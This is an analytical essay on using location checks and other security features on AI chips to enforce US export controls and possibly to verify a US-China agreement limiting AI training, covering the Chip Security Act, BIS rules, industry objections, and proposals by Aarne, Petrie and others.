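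Estimates of the cost differ. Brass and Aarne thought a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, writing for CSET, call the cost feasible but "non-trivial". This may be partly because they describe a larger system, in which an independent body would run the servers, one organization would keep track of where every chip should be even after several resales, and inspectors would follow up suspicious cases. They also think the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention, and they advise BIS to let companies try different methods before it requires any of them.

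### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. Grunewald and Fist say it would require location checks on restricted AI chips within six months. Exporters would then have to tell BIS if the checks stopped confirming that a chip was outside the countries of concern. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that exporters would have to report credible evidence of tampering or unauthorized use.

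The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and could choose what counts as one, including timed replies or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice because owners could otherwise move chips before inspectors arrived, and the Malaysian case supports this objection.

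The act's supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export control measures aimed at China into the bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

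The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation in November, and Rehman expected the final text in December. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Members of the committee want these bills included in the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays Politico's report, doesn't name the bills. Scott's support is a good sign for the act's supporters, but the act may not be among them.

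### Industry objections and Nvidia's own software

*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, answers Nvidia's complaint about back doors, kill switches and spyware by claiming that the act forbids all three. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This stops officials from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it does not prohibit a company from building one or Congress from requiring one later.

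The objection that location checks amount to spying is easier to answer, because a timed reply contains no customer data and gives only a rough limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that adds delay to its replies so that they reveal little beyond the fact that the chip is in a permitted region.

Nvidia's own work is evidence that the checks are practical. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the company has developed software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presents the software as a service for monitoring the health and inventory of a data center's chips, and planned to offer it first for its Blackwell generation. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative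 Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, that the act's tracking requirements were technically doable. Newsroom America's summary of the story added that the industry opposed the bill.

However, Nvidia's service does not achieve the act's purpose. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* notes that data center operators have to sign up for it, which a smuggler has no reason to do. The service is also reportedly only about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address. That is enough for managing inventory but is weak evidence against an owner who wants to deceive.

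Even if the check were compulsory, smugglers could keep their chips offline. Officials with a registry could see which chips had stopped responding and who bought them, and could then question the buyer, inspect the site or block further sales. The chips would keep working in China, since the act does not require a switch to turn them off. That concession answers Nvidia's main objection, but it also limits the act to catching the sellers and making the next shipment harder.

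### What a location leaves out

Officials would learn only where a chip is, even from a perfect check. A chip in a licensed Malaysian data center answers a nearby landmark just as quickly when it serves a local hospital as when it trains a large model for a Chinese company that rents it remotely. The reply does not identify the customer or show how much computation the chip has done. Officials would need the data center's customer records to find out who is using the chip. They would also need measurements of the chip's work to check a cap on training, such as the signed reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed in 2024.

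## From export controls to an agreement with China

Signed reports of a chip's use could help a government enforce its own export rules, and they could also help a rival check a cap on training. An agreement that included China would depend on five claims:

1. The most capable AI needs large numbers of advanced chips.
2. A few allied countries control the supply of those chips.
3. Access to export markets can persuade chip companies to add security features.
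4. The same features can later verify an agreement.
5. China will accept the features and trust what they report.

Lamberth and Scharre argued in 2023 that leading models need scarce chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers make the claims about supply, market access and later use in agreements. Their 2024 report, however, recommends cooperating on AI governance with "like-minded allies" such as the United Kingdom and the European Union. A treaty needs China's trust, whereas a government can enforce export controls without the target country's consent.

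### How much the best AI depends on chips

Janet Egan and James Sanders write in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that Chinese AI companies themselves call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck in their progress. Even so, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), another CNAS report, finds that Chinese models have stayed roughly 3 to 12 months behind American ones over the past two years. Remler attributes this partly to adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Export controls have also pushed Chinese developers toward designs that need less compute.

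In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) dispute that efficiency gains will make chip controls useless. They argue that the same gains usually improve the largest models too, so whoever has the most chips stays ahead and can use better models to build defenses. An agreement would therefore only have to govern the frontier as it advances.

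That reply works if the main danger comes from the most advanced models. Remler argues that governments should measure what a system can do, however far it trails its rivals. A Chinese model that could run a cyberattack on its own would threaten the United States even if American models were better. If Remler is right, a cap on the largest training runs would not stop many dangerous abilities from spreading among less advanced models. The number of chips still strongly affects who leads, but it is a poor guide to who can eventually reach a given ability.

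### Chips the allies do not control

Egan and Sanders estimate that the AI chips Chinese factories produce in 2026 will have the combined computing power of 390,000 Nvidia H200s. They averaged one forecast of 300,000 Huawei 910C chips with another of 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer model, and converted the result into H200 equivalents. The figure is uncertain and could be much higher if China overcomes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

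This output is small by American standards but large enough to matter for a treaty. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips performed 10^26 operations in 29 days. A tenth of China's estimated output, 39,000 chips of about the same speed, would take about 74 days. None of these chips would have the security features unless Beijing ordered its manufacturers to add them. The allies' control of the supply chain is therefore enough to put the features on most of the world's advanced chips, but a treaty would need China to join as a chipmaker as well as a buyer.

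Older chips are another gap. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI data that Egan and Sanders use, and none has the hardened security module that the 2024 report proposes. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by inspections and, where possible, new hardware for existing chips. They expect the census to find most of the chips because a few large companies own them, but they think it would be very hard to prove that a government had no secret data center.

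### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also train a model on chips it does not own. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they need a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is outside China. This requirement did not cover data centers with other owners, which could still rent computing time to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close this gap and, according to BIS (2026), to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

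The license requirement applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese customers a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed in the earlier example, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A customer below the threshold could run a finished model or train a small one, but could not train a leading one.

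Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centers that already did so have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license.

Enforcement will depend on what exporters and data centers know about their customers, since the requirement applies only when the seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. A Chinese company might rent from several unconnected data centers and stay below the limit at each, although training one model across them would be difficult. BIS therefore has reason to want reliable reports of who uses a chip and how much.

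### Paying for security with market access

Chip companies have little reason to spend money on features that mainly serve regulators. Aarne, Fist and Withers propose "advance export market commitments" as an incentive. They borrow the idea from vaccines, where governments have guaranteed a market for a product before anyone has developed it. For chips, the Commerce Department would promise a company better access to foreign buyers if it built a specified set of security features. The department might promise not to extend export controls to more countries, or to stop refusing most licenses for lower-risk customers in China. This would require no public money, because the reward would come from sales the government would otherwise block.

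Tao Burga, Fist's co-author on the chip supply chain, turned a similar idea into draft regulation in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. He started from an exception that let each company in many countries import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $42.5 million, a year without a license. He proposed cutting the limit to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling but leaving it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. A chip could qualify by regularly proving that it had not moved to a forbidden country or, once the technology was ready, by becoming much less useful for prohibited work such as training certain large models. Either way, it would have to resist or reveal tampering.

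Burga's version excludes China and Russia because a state could probably find a way around the protections. This makes sense for export control, but it removes the incentive that might have put governable chips in Chinese data centers. The exception has also lost its legal basis, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS stopped enforcing the rule that May and formally rescinded most of it, including several license exceptions, in November 2026.

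The US government has since offered China access to chips on different terms. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licenses to export the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. A tariff gives the government 25 percent of the value of each sale. Exporters must screen their customers and send the chips to an American laboratory for testing, but the tests measure performance, and the rule does not require location verification. The government thus gave away much of the access that Aarne, Fist and Withers had wanted to trade for security features.

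Market access may also be a weaker reward than it looked in 2024. Egan and Sanders report that Chinese customs officials told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, while the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving in September. A promise of sales in China is worth little while Beijing discourages buyers. Chip companies also gain less from a new market when they can already sell everything they make, and the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, said its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand.

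The incentive could work better in Malaysia and the four other countries where the November rule added license requirements, because companies there still want to buy the chips.

### Checking American data centers too

Washington checks foreign chip owners under export controls, but China would also want to check American data centers under a treaty. Those data centers held about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Egan and Sanders. The CNAS design also covers chips sold in the United States, but access to export markets gives a company a reason to secure only the chips it exports. The United States would probably need a law or a purchasing rule to cover chips sold domestically, and American companies would have to accept that a foreign government could learn how much computing they had done.

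The features closest to ready, such as location checks, are also the least useful for verifying a cap on training. So the claim that the same features can serve both export controls and an agreement with China holds for the basic parts, such as a secure identity for each chip, but much less for the finished system.

### Why China might distrust the hardware

A Chinese official would have to consider whether an American chip contained a hidden way to report false figures, leak data or shut down a data center. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think such a flaw could be even harder to find in a chip's physical defenses, because designing them is a less established science than cryptography.

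China's treatment of Nvidia shows that this concern can affect trade. In 2025, the Chinese regulator summoned the company over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export controls. The summons doesn't prove that Chinese officials believed the allegation, because Beijing also wants customers to buy domestic chips. Egan and Sanders similarly note that unclear restrictions on the H200 help Huawei grow and preserve China's bargaining power. Whatever its motive, if Beijing can refuse an ordinary American chip on security grounds, it can more easily refuse one that an American authority can switch off.

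### Rules that no single country controls

Aarne and Petrie propose that no single country control the hardware. Aarne also co-wrote the 2024 CNAS report, but the newer work directly addresses trust between rivals. It considers three ways to design the secure parts. Countries could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or each build a separate security processor for the same device. With two processors, the chip would lock if their outputs differed, so neither side could use a back door without the other's help. Nested enclosures might protect the place where the device compares the outputs. Doubling the parts might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

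Each side would also watch production. Inspectors might test one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a saboteur had compromised 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one, though they would still have to recognize the flaw.

Aarne and Petrie then compare two kinds of agreement. In one, chips only report how they are used, and a country that sees a violation responds by other means, such as leaving the agreement. In the other, the chips enforce common rules themselves, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a compute threshold until it has passed safety checks.

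In the self-enforcing version, every major state or bloc would have to sign any change to the rules with its own cryptographic key. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, which would force owners to install the next one. If governments could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so no country could shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

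This protects China and the United States from each other's sudden decisions. But a country that secretly learned to evade the rules could veto any fix, and its rivals would still be bound by the rules. A country might also secretly obtain an extension of an older, looser set of rules and keep using it in some of its data centers. Aarne and Petrie therefore tend to think an agreement based on reports would be more stable, because a side that detected cheating could immediately resume its own work.

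They use a simple model to ask whether either side would cheat. Let the present balance of power be worth 1, and let losing the race or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. If winning is worth W, p is the chance of winning after breaking the agreement first, and c is the chance that a renewed race ends in catastrophe, a simplified version of the calculation says that a country should keep the agreement when:

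(1 − c) × p × W < 1

With W = 1.5 and p = 0.75, the risk of catastrophe must exceed about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent that Aarne and Petrie give. If winning is worth twice the present balance, that threshold rises to 33 percent. The case for stability therefore depends heavily on how much governments want to win, the factor Scharre and Lamberth also thought mattered most.

### Keeping a lead and offering reassurance

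Using chips to preserve an American lead makes them less suitable for reassuring China. For example, a register of Chinese data centers would help inspectors check compliance with a training cap, but it would also help American investigators find smuggled chips. Beijing would be very unlikely to declare those chips unless Washington promised not to use the information against the owners or their suppliers.

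Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both developing verification for agreements between parties that distrust each other and extending the American lead partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A lead could make China more willing to accept limits, but it would also give the United States more to lose by accepting them. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a better chance of winning makes a party more tempted to leave an agreement. They expect countries that are falling behind to seek limits on everyone's power while they still have leverage, and leading countries to offer narrower promises not to threaten others.

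In 2026, CNAS researchers gave priority to preserving the American lead over China. Egan and Sanders oppose the H200 sales because the United States could sell China nearly 900,000 of these chips or their equivalents, more than twice China's estimated output for the year. They think location checks would partly address diversion, but doubt that American companies can stop banned users in China from using the chips through the cloud. In a later article, which CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarizes, Egan and Michelle Nie call for controls on chipmaking equipment to restrict China's production for years to come.

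Remler makes six recommendations in *Red Lines*, including rapid government tests of Chinese models, warnings about their security flaws and monthly meetings with allies. None would set a verified limit on AI in both countries. Remler also says the threats require more aggressive measures, such as tighter export controls.

Jacob Stokes gives diplomacy a larger role in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He wants Washington to discuss AGI with China and develop a way to track the inputs needed to build it. But he also recommends keeping American technology out of China's AI development, studying when the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China builds it first. Tracking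 inputs could provide some of the information a treaty would need, but Stokes does not recommend a verified cap.

Stokes and Remler also argue for talks on military AI, with measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic constraints on new weapons. These recent CNAS authors support communication with China and, in some cases, better monitoring of it, but they have not taken up the 2024 report's suggestion that chips might be used to verify an agreement.

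### Inspectors instead of chips

Choussat and Khoja proposed in August 2026 that governments place human inspectors inside AI companies. Inspections could begin without waiting years for new chips to replace old ones, and they would not require China to trust an American security module. Inspectors could also ask why a company was running an experiment. A chip often can't determine whether a computation is harmful because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, that may depend on what people do with the result.

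Inspectors would have access to secrets, and one who could recognize a dangerous project might also recognize a valuable research idea, while a chip could report only the agreed figure. Inspectors would cover only the sites that a government let them enter, and the government could expel them, although that would be a clear warning. Chips have a similar weakness if their owner disconnects them. Inspectors and chips would probably work best together, and Aarne and Petrie's own plan relies on random visits to data centers and on intelligence agencies looking for secret ones.

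American and Chinese researchers also produced a joint study of verification in November 2026. Such work lets specialists on both sides examine the same methods before their governments have agreed on anything to verify, but it does not commit either government to using those methods.

### What the governments have discussed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from their statements do not mention chips or verification.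 The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

The agenda Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on November 10 included assessing advanced models before deployment, maintaining human oversight, and sending rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the next round of talks was still due that month, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Of these subjects, testing before deployment comes closest to verification, because each government would want evidence that the other's companies had run the tests on the models they released.
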